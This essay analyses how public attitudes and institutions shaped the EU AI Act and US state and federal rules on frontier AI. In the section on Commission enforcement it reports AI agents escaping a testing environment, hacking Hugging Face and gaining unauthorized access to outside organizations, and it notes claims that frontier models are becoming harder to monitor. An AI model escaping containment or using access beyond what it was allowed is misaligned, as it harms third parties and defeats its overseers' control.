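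Counting each risk equally also gives an obscure solvent the same weight as climate change. The work of Wiener and his colleagues is the better guide to how heavily the two governments regulate overall. For a technology as prominent as AI, Vogel's cases are probably more relevant, though he may have chosen them partly because the two sides differed on them.

American companies have more reason than European ones to fear lawsuits and large damages after an accident, which can discourage them from taking risks that no regulation forbids. Comparing regulations alone therefore makes the United States look less cautious than it is. It is unclear how much this matters for frontier AI, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns.

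### Markets against rights?

In *Digital Empires* (2023), Anu Bradford, a Finnish-American law professor at Columbia University, describes the American approach to digital technology as market-driven, because the government trusts companies to innovate and keeps its own role small. She calls the European approach rights-driven, because governments intervene to protect fundamental rights, democracy and a fair distribution of the gains. She calls China's approach state-driven, because the government uses technology to strengthen its own control and the country's power.

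These models fairly summarize many disputes about privacy and online speech, but both Western ones fit AI policy less neatly. The AI Act's main legal basis is the EU's power to create a single market, and much of its structure comes from safety laws for products such as machinery and toys. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argued in *The EU AI Act: A Medley of Product Safety and Fundamental Rights?* (2023) that product-safety law is badly suited to protecting rights. An engineer can measure the lead in a toy, but there is no comparable test of whether an AI system treats job applicants with dignity.

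The Trump administration's AI policy includes a good deal of state direction. The Action Plan would have federal agencies buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". It also promotes the export of American chips, models and standards to allies and restricts chip sales to rivals.

Bradford's models describe governments rather than public opinion. "Market-driven" is a reasonable label for much of Washington's recent policy, but most voters didn't ask for that approach. American polls show demand for more AI regulation, which fits Bradford's view that the American model was losing support even at home.

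### Can a tradition that changed in a generation be cultural?

If Vogel is right, the United States went from usually being stricter than Europe to usually being more lenient within about 20 years. Cultural values rarely change that quickly, and a change in values would not explain why the United States remained stricter on some risks. If Wiener and his colleagues are right, there was little overall difference for values to explain.

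Part of the change came from new procedures for passing European laws. Before the late 1980s, a single national government could block most European environmental laws. New treaties let most decisions pass by a qualified majority and gave the European Parliament more power. These changes could have led to stricter rules even if European attitudes toward risk had stayed the same.

Culture is a more convincing explanation if it means legal and administrative habits. These can begin with a specific decision, such as Reagan's order on cost-benefit analysis, and then last for decades. The EU's practice of setting safety requirements before a product goes on sale is one such habit. It could have influenced the AI Act, even though it is far too recent to reflect an ancient European temperament.

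Jasanoff's work suggests a subtler defense, that Americans may have kept the same adversarial way of settling disputes while the winners changed. In the 1970s, environmental groups went to court to force agencies to act, and later companies became more successful at using the courts to stop agencies from acting. If so, the adversarial style is a lasting part of American culture, but it doesn't help predict whether the resulting rules will be strict.

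Tradition can explain an AI law only if there is evidence that officials relied on it when they wrote the law. For the EU's AI Act, such evidence could be that the drafters copied their approach from earlier European laws, or that they rejected a lighter alternative because it conflicted with established practice. The Act being European and strict isn't enough, since American officials once wrote similarly strict laws.

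## How did attitudes shape the EU AI Act?

The officials who wrote the AI Act copied from earlier European laws. Their documents show how they did so, what they knew about public opinion, and what use they made of it.

### Who first asked for a law?

The European Parliament made the first formal request for rules in February 2017, when its members voted by a wide margin for the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The resolution begins with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague and notes that AI could one day surpass human intellectual capacity. Members wanted humans to keep control of intelligent machines at all times, as well as a register of advanced robots and a "black box" in each one to record its decisions. They said the rules would reflect "intrinsically European and universal humanistic values".

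Members also had economic reasons. A single set of rules would let companies plan for the whole EU market, and EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) quotes their worry that Europe would otherwise have to follow standards set by other countries. They asked for a cautious approach, partly to avoid stifling innovation.

The 2017 Eurobarometer found that 88% of EU residents agreed that robots and AI require careful management, but it can't have prompted the resolution, because interviewers asked the question a month after the vote. Earlier Eurobarometers had found similar agreement about robots, so members may well have known what the public thought, though they didn't always act on it. Most Europeans feared that robots would take jobs, but Insurance Journal (2017) reports that members pleased the robotics industry by rejecting a tax on robot owners that would have paid for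 retraining workers.

The resolution was only a recommendation, which the Commission could refuse if it gave reasons. For two years the Commission produced ethical guidelines instead of a law. In July 2019, Ursula von der Leyen needed Parliament's votes to become Commission president. She promised to propose legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days, and won by nine votes. Because the vote was so close, she had good reason to offer members something they had already asked for. She made this promise before the Commission asked the public whether it wanted a law.

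### What did the public consultation change?

Instead of a law, the European Commission published a White Paper setting out ideas for legislation in February 2020, and invited comments until June. Its *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) reports 1,215 responses to the questionnaire, 84% from EU countries. By the Commission's later count, 406 came from citizens, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil-society groups, 152 from academic institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others.

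Of those who answered the question, 42% wanted a new law, 33% thought existing laws might have gaps, and only 3% thought existing laws were fully sufficient. Citizens and businesses disagreed sharply, and so did businesses of different sizes. Among small and medium-sized companies, 41% saw a need for a new law, compared with 11% among large ones. The table compares what citizens and businesses wanted with what the Commission proposed a year later.

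| Opinion | Citizens (%) | Businesses (%) | The Commission's 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new law is necessary | 56 | 19 | A new law |
| New requirements should cover only high-risk uses | 39 | 55 | Most requirements covered only high-risk uses |
| Governments should ban remote biometric identification in public places | 55 | 4 | A ban on live use by police, with exceptions |

The Commission proposed a law, as the citizens wanted, with the scope that the businesses preferred. The proposal fell well short of what most of the citizens wanted on remote biometric identification, which means picking people out of a crowd by their face, voice or way of walking.

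However, these citizens don't represent the public, because they were 406 people, out of about 450 million, who chose to fill in a long questionnaire about AI policy. The overall result also depended on which organizations took part. If twice as many businesses had replied with the same views, support for a new law would have fallen from 42% to about 37%.

A campaign on biometric surveillance better shows how many people cared enough to act. From February 2021, a coalition of digital-rights groups collected signatures for a ban under an EU procedure that obliges the Commission to respond to a petition with a million signatures. Fewer than 100,000 people signed. Parliament still voted in 2023 for a complete ban on live biometric identification in public places, and national governments then insisted on exceptions for the police. The campaigners never mobilized a large part of the public, and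 succeeded mainly in persuading members of Parliament.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which explains the choice of policy, describes the new law as entrusted to the Commission by national leaders, "requested by" Parliament and "supported by" the consultation. This is a fair description of the consultation's role, which was to give the Commission evidence for a decision politicians had already made and to show who would object. "Supported" is a little generous, since fewer than half of respondents asked for a new law, but three quarters thought existing law might be inadequate.

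### Where did the 2021 proposal come from?

The Commission compared options for the law ranging from a voluntary label for trustworthy AI to mandatory requirements for every AI system, regardless of risk. It chose mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

The AI Act's method came from European product-safety law. Since 1985, EU legislators have written general safety requirements into law and left the technical details to standards organizations. A manufacturer that follows the standards can presume its product complies with the law. The manufacturer checks the product, sometimes with an outside inspector, and attaches the CE mark before selling it. National authorities can later remove unsafe products from the market. According to the impact assessment, the EU already regulated more than 20 sectors this way, including toys, medical devices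 and radio equipment. The proposal applied the same procedure to AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

Nearly every step in the AI Act resembles one in the EU's machinery safety rules, which is good evidence that administrative habit shaped the law. If public attitudes had determined the design, it would probably differ more from the rules for toys, since people worry about AI for different reasons.

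The same habit also explains why the Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models, although OpenAI had offered businesses access to GPT-3 since the previous year. Product-safety law classifies a product by its intended purpose, and a large language model has no single purpose. A company that used such a model to rank job applicants would have had to meet the rules for hiring systems, but the model's developer might have had no duties.

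The Commission treated public opinion mostly as something the law should improve. Its impact assessment says that robust requirements would give citizens "the confidence to embrace AI-based solutions" and encourage businesses to develop them. National governments reasoned similarly. In comments collected by the Council of the European Union (2021), Denmark asked for rules that would secure citizens' trust without unnecessarily harming innovation or competitiveness, and called innovation and trustworthiness "two sides of the same coin". Officials thus treated public distrust as an obstacle to the use of AI, which is different from trying to give the public the rules it wanted.

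### Did ChatGPT put frontier models into the law?

National governments started discussing frontier models a year before ChatGPT made them a priority. In November 2021, Slovenia, which was chairing the Council's meetings, circulated a draft with an article that would have exempted most developers of general-purpose AI systems. France later suggested imposing some duties on them. The Council adopted its position on December 6, 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT, which was too soon for the text to have been a response to it. The position would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, with the details to follow.

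In 2021, the Future of Life Institute urged legislators to cover general-purpose systems. OpenAI argued against this, telling EU officials in a 2022 document that Time magazine later published that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Few voters had heard of either argument, because few had used a large language model.

ChatGPT changed the politics of the AI Act within months. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI training. In April, 12 members of Parliament, including the two leading the work on the Act, replied with a letter. They found parts of the pause letter too alarmist but agreed with its main message. They promised rules specifically for foundation models, then the term for large general-purpose models, and asked von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a summit on very powerful AI.

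In June 2023, Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The position would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy, register their models, and publish summaries of the copyrighted material used to train them.

The members' letter is the best evidence that events influenced the law. Its signatories cited the speed of recent progress and the warnings of experts, but not a shift in opinion among European voters. Public excitement about ChatGPT probably also had an effect, since members saw the same news coverage as the public and faced an election in June 2024. But the vote was so lopsided that few members can have thought supporting the rules would hurt them with voters or their own parties.

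### Why did France, Germany and Italy resist?

By autumn 2023, Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text and seemed close to a tiered compromise on foundation models, with light duties for most and stricter ones for the most powerful. On November 10, French, German and Italian officials rejected any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of the meeting.

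In a short joint paper later that month, the three governments said the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Developers would publish a "model card" describing each model's abilities and limits, and would follow codes of conduct. They called this "mandatory self-regulation", but proposed that there be no penalties at first.

Two companies featured heavily in the dispute. One was Mistral, founded in Paris in the spring of 2023. Cédric O, its adviser and shareholder, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. He warned that the law could kill the company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly argued for returning to the original idea of regulating products. The other company was Aleph Alpha, a developer in Heidelberg, which announced in early November that it had raised about $500 million from investors including Bosch, SAP and the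 owner of Lidl supermarkets. Germany's economy minister welcomed the investment and supported lighter rules for models.

Governments listened because each company offered its country a chance of competing with OpenAI, and few other European companies did. Larger businesses had already objected to Parliament's rules in June, when more than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus, Siemens and Renault, signed a letter warning that the rules would drive AI companies abroad. But governments may already have agreed with the companies. Emmanuel Macron had wanted a French AI industry since at least 2018, and the German coalition included a pro-business party that was wary of regulation. No published document shows how much each influence counted.

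Public attitudes don't explain the resistance. In Pew's 2025 survey, Italians were the most worried of the nine EU publics and Germans the least, yet both governments signed the paper. The survey came later, but it is implausible that Italians went from carefree to the most worried in two years. Europeans' overwhelming support for "careful management" did little to restrain the three governments, since it didn't rule out self-regulation.

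The negotiators agreed late on December 8, after three days of talks. Developers of all general-purpose models would have transparency duties, and developers of the most powerful models would also have safety duties. France, Germany and Italy won some of what they wanted, because developers could use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance and makers of open-source models got exemptions. Parliament kept binding duties and fines.

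The dividing line suited Mistral. Developers measure training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs, and a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The factor of 6 counts the operations for each parameter and token. The negotiators set the line at 10²⁵ operations. Mistral 7B, which the company had released that September, has about 7.3 billion parameters, so to cross the line it would have needed:

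10²⁵ / (6 × 7.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is about 230 trillion tokens, more than 100 times the 2 trillion that Meta used to train its Llama 2 models that year. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the limit. The strictest duties therefore fell first on American companies.

In February 2024, after the governments had approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in it. Several members of Parliament complained that the supposed defense of European independence had also benefited a large American company. Whatever Mistral intended, the episode suggests that the governments had been protecting a European alternative they hoped would develop, rather than one that was already established.

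### What does the Act require of frontier models?

The Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is open to interpretation, so the European Commission also uses a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably qualifies if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video.

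Systemic risk is large-scale risk from the most capable of these models. Under Article 51 of the Act, regulators presume that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the same approximation, training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens would exceed this threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

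| | GPAI model | GPAI model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute used as a guide | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data | The same, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Open-source models | Exempt from some duties | Not exempt |

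Article 55 sets out the additional duties. A developer must evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and protect both the model and the computers that run it. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model isn't dangerous enough to belong in the category.

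Training compute is a crude measure of danger because a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, and a developer can improve a model after training by giving it tools or more time to reason. A compute threshold is still useful because a company can calculate the figure before it has a finished model to test. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold as technology advances.

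The Act comes closest to discussing people's fears about AGI in its introductory notes, known as recitals. Recital 110 lists possible systemic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This last risk is that an AI system might pursue aims its developers didn't intend, and people might be unable to stop it.

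The passage draws heavily on international documents. The phrase about control and human intent comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU signed at the British AI safety summit in November 2023, along with the United States, China and other countries. Much of the rest follows a code of conduct that the G7 group of rich democracies had published two days earlier. The recital attributes the list to "international approaches". Like the Act, Biden's executive order of the same week used a compute threshold, in its case to identify models whose developers had to report to the government, but it set the limit ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. For a few months, then, American and European officials expressed similar worries in nearly the same words.

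The Act does not forbid the pursuit of AGI. The European Commission lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and, since December 2026, apps that generate nude images of people without their consent. A company may train a model that outperforms people at every cognitive task if the company assesses and reduces the risks and does the required reporting. By contrast, most British adults in ControlAI's 2025 poll favored prohibiting smarter-than-human AI, though it is unclear whether most EU citizens would agree.

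A developer that never sells its most powerful model may avoid many of the Act's duties. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the law excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This follows from the product-safety approach, since a product that stays in the laboratory can't hurt consumers. The exclusion fits frontier AI poorly, because a model might escape or cause harm during testing.

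### Who wrote the Code of Practice?

The Act describes the duties of frontier developers in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns them into detailed commitments. Independent experts drafted the Code, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who has warned about human extinction from AI, helped lead the work on safety.

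The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who sign that chapter must consider at least the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test the model against it, and hold back or restrict the model if the risk is too high. This makes the Code much more specific about frontier AI than the Act, but the companies still choose much of the standard by which regulators will judge them.

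Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the underlying duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code went beyond the Act. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for formal technical standards for these models, according to the European Parliament's research service, so the Code remains the main practical guide.

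The drafting process gave organized interests plenty of access and the general public very little. This is normal for technical rules, and the average voter would struggle to comment on how to test a model for biological weapons knowledge. As a result, experts' fears probably influenced the Code more than the public's did. Job losses, for example, worry many more people than rogue AI but are not among the four dangers.

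### How has the Commission used its powers?

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The new powers took effect just after a series of alarming incidents. That summer, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In August, the Commission asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques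 de sécurité*. The incidents can explain the urgency of the safety questions, but the Commission would presumably have asked about copyright anyway.

The Commission then toughened its language. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the developers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

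In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that summarizes Euronews reporting.

Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies models that escape during testing as the difficult case. If a model was not yet on the market, its developer can point to the exclusion for research. The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale. Both arguments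 have some force, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

Uuk reports that the Commission sent the two companies further questions in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the answers in early December and could open formal investigations that month.

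The Commission is also trying again to negotiate a global agreement on AI. Virkkunen has raised it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and will probably happen again. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes, EU officials hope that American voters' anger at technology companies will make Washington more willing to agree. American public opinion may therefore matter most to this part of European policy.

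### Does the Act express European values?

One reading is that the Act puts European values into law. Another is that it is ordinary product-safety and single-market law justified by public concern.

The Act's opening sentence seems to favor the second reading, but it proves little about officials' motives. The stated purpose is to improve the working of the internal market, "in accordance with Union values" (European Parliament and Council, 2024). The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to protect people from AI, so lawyers based most of the Act on Article 114, the single-market power. Parliament had suggested that article in 2017, in the same resolution that referred to humanistic values. Even officials motivated entirely by human dignity would have had to write much the same opening sentence.

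Values explain some of the Act's rules better than market-building does. Hardly any European company was selling social scoring systems in 2021, so banning them did little for trade between member states. The ban makes sense as a statement about how governments should treat people. So does the requirement Parliament added for some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

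Attitudes explain other parts of the Act poorly. It doesn't stop a European company from exporting a system that would be illegal to use in Europe, such as one for social scoring, even though the system would be no less harmful to people elsewhere. It also exempts military uses, largely because national governments keep control of defense. The high-risk rules, which make up much of the law, closely follow the safety procedures for machinery and toys, so drafters with different values might have changed the list of high-risk uses but probably not the method.

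The phrase "European values" is also too flexible to explain the fight over frontier models. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules in a joint paper titled "An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act". Parliament invoked the same values when it demanded those rules.

The evidence better supports the single-market reading for the Act as a whole, except for the prohibitions and the rules on fundamental rights. Public concern contributed to the decision to regulate but didn't determine which rules the EU chose. Officials believed that Europeans wouldn't use AI they didn't trust, and public concern made it awkward for any government to argue openly for no rules at all.

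Neither reading explains the chapter on frontier models well, because the values in the EU treaties and the law on product safety were the same in 2021, when the Commission left such models out, as in 2023, when negotiators spent days arguing about them. ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it prompted the change, and they came while the text was still open. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years later, the Act would probably have contained little more on frontier models than the thin provisions that ministers approved in December 2022.

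## How has American opinion shaped US rules on frontier AI?

No federal statute requires an American company to test a frontier model before releasing it or to report an accident to the government. About two thirds of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but the binding rules on frontier models come from states, mainly California and New York. The White House has been trying for the past year to get rid of state AI laws it considers burdensome.

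### What rules apply in December 2026?

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* Federal policy on frontier models therefore rests on presidential orders. The most relevant order, dated June 2, 2026, directs agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways of evaluating advanced AI, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the order relies on voluntary cooperation and expressly disclaims any power to require a license or advance approval for a model.

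Even this mild order was delayed. The White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing, Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. In September, the administration presented an accord with the industry alongside its "Super Intelligence" order, Robles reports.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The table compares them with the EU's rules for models with systemic risk.

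| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same group | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
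| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 covers "catastrophic" risks, in which a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The danger must come from help with weapons of mass destruction, from crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from the model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a plan for measuring and reducing these risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law also protects employees who warn the authorities.

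The EU's rules are tougher than California's in most respects. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. California's SB 53 lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, and the EU's Code of Practice largely does too. But unlike the EU's rules, SB 53 doesn't let officials order a model off the market.

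California goes further than the EU's AI Act on models that developers use only inside the company. Large developers must regularly send summaries of the catastrophic risks from these models to the state. The AI Act may not cover such models because it excludes research.

### Did Californians want SB 1047?

SB 53 is a less ambitious successor to SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. SB 1047 covered models that required more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by large margins in August.

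Supporters and opponents of the bill each had a poll showing that Californians agreed with them. In early August 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which supported the bill, found 65% of voters in favor and 25% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favor and 46% against.

The wording probably explains nearly all of the difference between the two polls. The AI Policy Institute described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable if they caused a catastrophe after failing to take precautions, and it didn't mention any cost. The Chamber told people that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines to satisfy state bureaucrats, and that companies might leave California. Few small startups spend $100 million training one model, so the Chamber's description was the more misleading of the two. But very few voters can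 have had a prior opinion of SB 1047, so both polls measured what people thought of a description they had just read.

Governor Gavin Newsom could therefore veto the bill in September without defying any firm public view. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and so did Elon Musk. Newsom was also in his last permitted term, so he would not face California's voters for re-election as governor.

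### Why did the next two bills succeed?

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on frontier models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match. He left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and most of its liability. Anthropic endorsed the revised bill. To avoid additional American rules, OpenAI asked California to treat companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice as already compliant. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

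New York weakened its bill in a similar way. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with votes from both parties. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After months of negotiation, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December, but only once legislators had agreed to make it similar to SB 53. Their changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

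Public opinion helps explain why both governors wanted to sign a bill, but it explains the bills' contents much less well. Support for regulation didn't fall in polls between the strong versions and the weak ones; if anything, Americans were growing more worried. But neither governor would accept the strong version, and companies in both states had lobbied hard for changes.

### Why did 99 senators vote against a moratorium?

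In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The moratorium would have stopped California and New York from enforcing laws like the ones they later passed. Few people had noticed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about it and would have voted no if she had.

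Opposition to the moratorium grew once people noticed it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposed the moratorium, found voters against it by about three to one. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save the plan by tying it to federal money for broadband. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on children's safety, but Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

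The vote count overstates the Senate's opposition to the moratorium, which makes this look like a clearer case of Congress following public opinion on AI than it was. Cruz himself voted for removal. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium was going to fail, and its supporters had nothing to gain from voting for it on the record. The outcome depended on a handful of Republicans, who were hearing from governors defending their own powers, from parents' groups, and in Blackburn's case from Nashville musicians who wanted to keep a state law against AI imitations of their voices. Public hostility made these groups more persuasive, and it must have helped that nobody could point to voters who wanted the moratorium. It's hard to believe that hostile polls alone would have been enough.

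### Can a president erase state laws instead?

Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill in late 2025 and failed. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them.

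An executive order can't repeal a state law. To override one, the administration must persuade Congress to pass a statute or a court to find the state law invalid, for instance because it burdens trade between states. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which concerns decisions such as hiring rather than frontier models. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the December order and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

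An order can still discourage states from passing new laws. In February 2026, the White House told Utah legislators that it was categorically opposed to a transparency bill for frontier developers. The bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, stalled.

Congress came closer to a deal in June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such audits. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups attacked it. A safety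 group quoted by Roll Call thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Legislators can't learn from polls whether to accept this bargain. Half of voters would let states act until Congress passes federal rules. Someone with that view could support the draft because it contains federal rules, or oppose it because it would freeze state laws on subjects that those rules don't cover.

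### What stands between public concern and a federal law?

The simplest obstacle is that hardly anyone bases their vote on AI. In June 2026, the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to name the country's biggest issue. AI was the first choice of 1% and the first or second choice of 4%, compared with 46% for the cost of living. A month later, Pew Research Center asked registered voters an open-ended question about which single issue they most wanted local candidates for Congress to discuss. Fewer than 4% named AI.

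In a spring survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% put AI or data centers among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in November, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Members of Congress can ignore a two-thirds majority on AI regulation with little political risk if those people vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

Neither party is united on AI regulation. The White House wants few rules, but Blackburn, several Republican governors and Fiefia wanted states to keep their powers. Among Democrats, Trahan was willing to give up state laws in exchange for federal audits, but many of her colleagues were not. The journalist Clara Ence Morse told PBS News that AI policy doesn't yet have a Republican line and a Democratic line, so a politician's general ideology is a poor guide to their position. These divisions make cross-party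 alliances possible, but no party leader can deliver a bloc of votes.

The Senate's 60-vote hurdle and the president's veto are among the reasons popular rules fail, but the hurdles in Congress have also protected state laws. Attempts to preempt those laws have failed repeatedly, even with the president's party in control of Congress. The American system favors existing law, which for frontier AI now consists of weak federal rules and a few state ones.

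Companies have spent heavily to influence future AI rules. In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying across all subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million when it launched in August 2025 (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). It had raised $125 million by the end of that year, and Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state politics. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and is separate from the polling company Public First.

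Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Spending like this can discourage other legislators from pursuing bills on frontier models, even if it doesn't defeat anyone. But industry-backed groups struggled to turn their money into election victories in 2026, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

Finally, opponents argue that regulation would let China win. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licensing powerful models when he testified to the Senate in 2023, but at a 2025 Senate hearing on winning the AI race, he called requiring government approval before release "disastrous" for American leadership. The argument seems to persuade officials more than voters, who were slightly more willing to fall behind for the sake of safety than to take risks to stay ahead. Because so few people base their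 vote on AI, officials can act on the argument anyway.

### Did AI win the midterms for the Democrats?

In November 2026, Democrats won control of the House and the Senate. The Financial Times, citing voter surveys, reported that they won partly because of concerns about AI and data centers. If so, the claim that hardly anyone votes based on AI is out of date.

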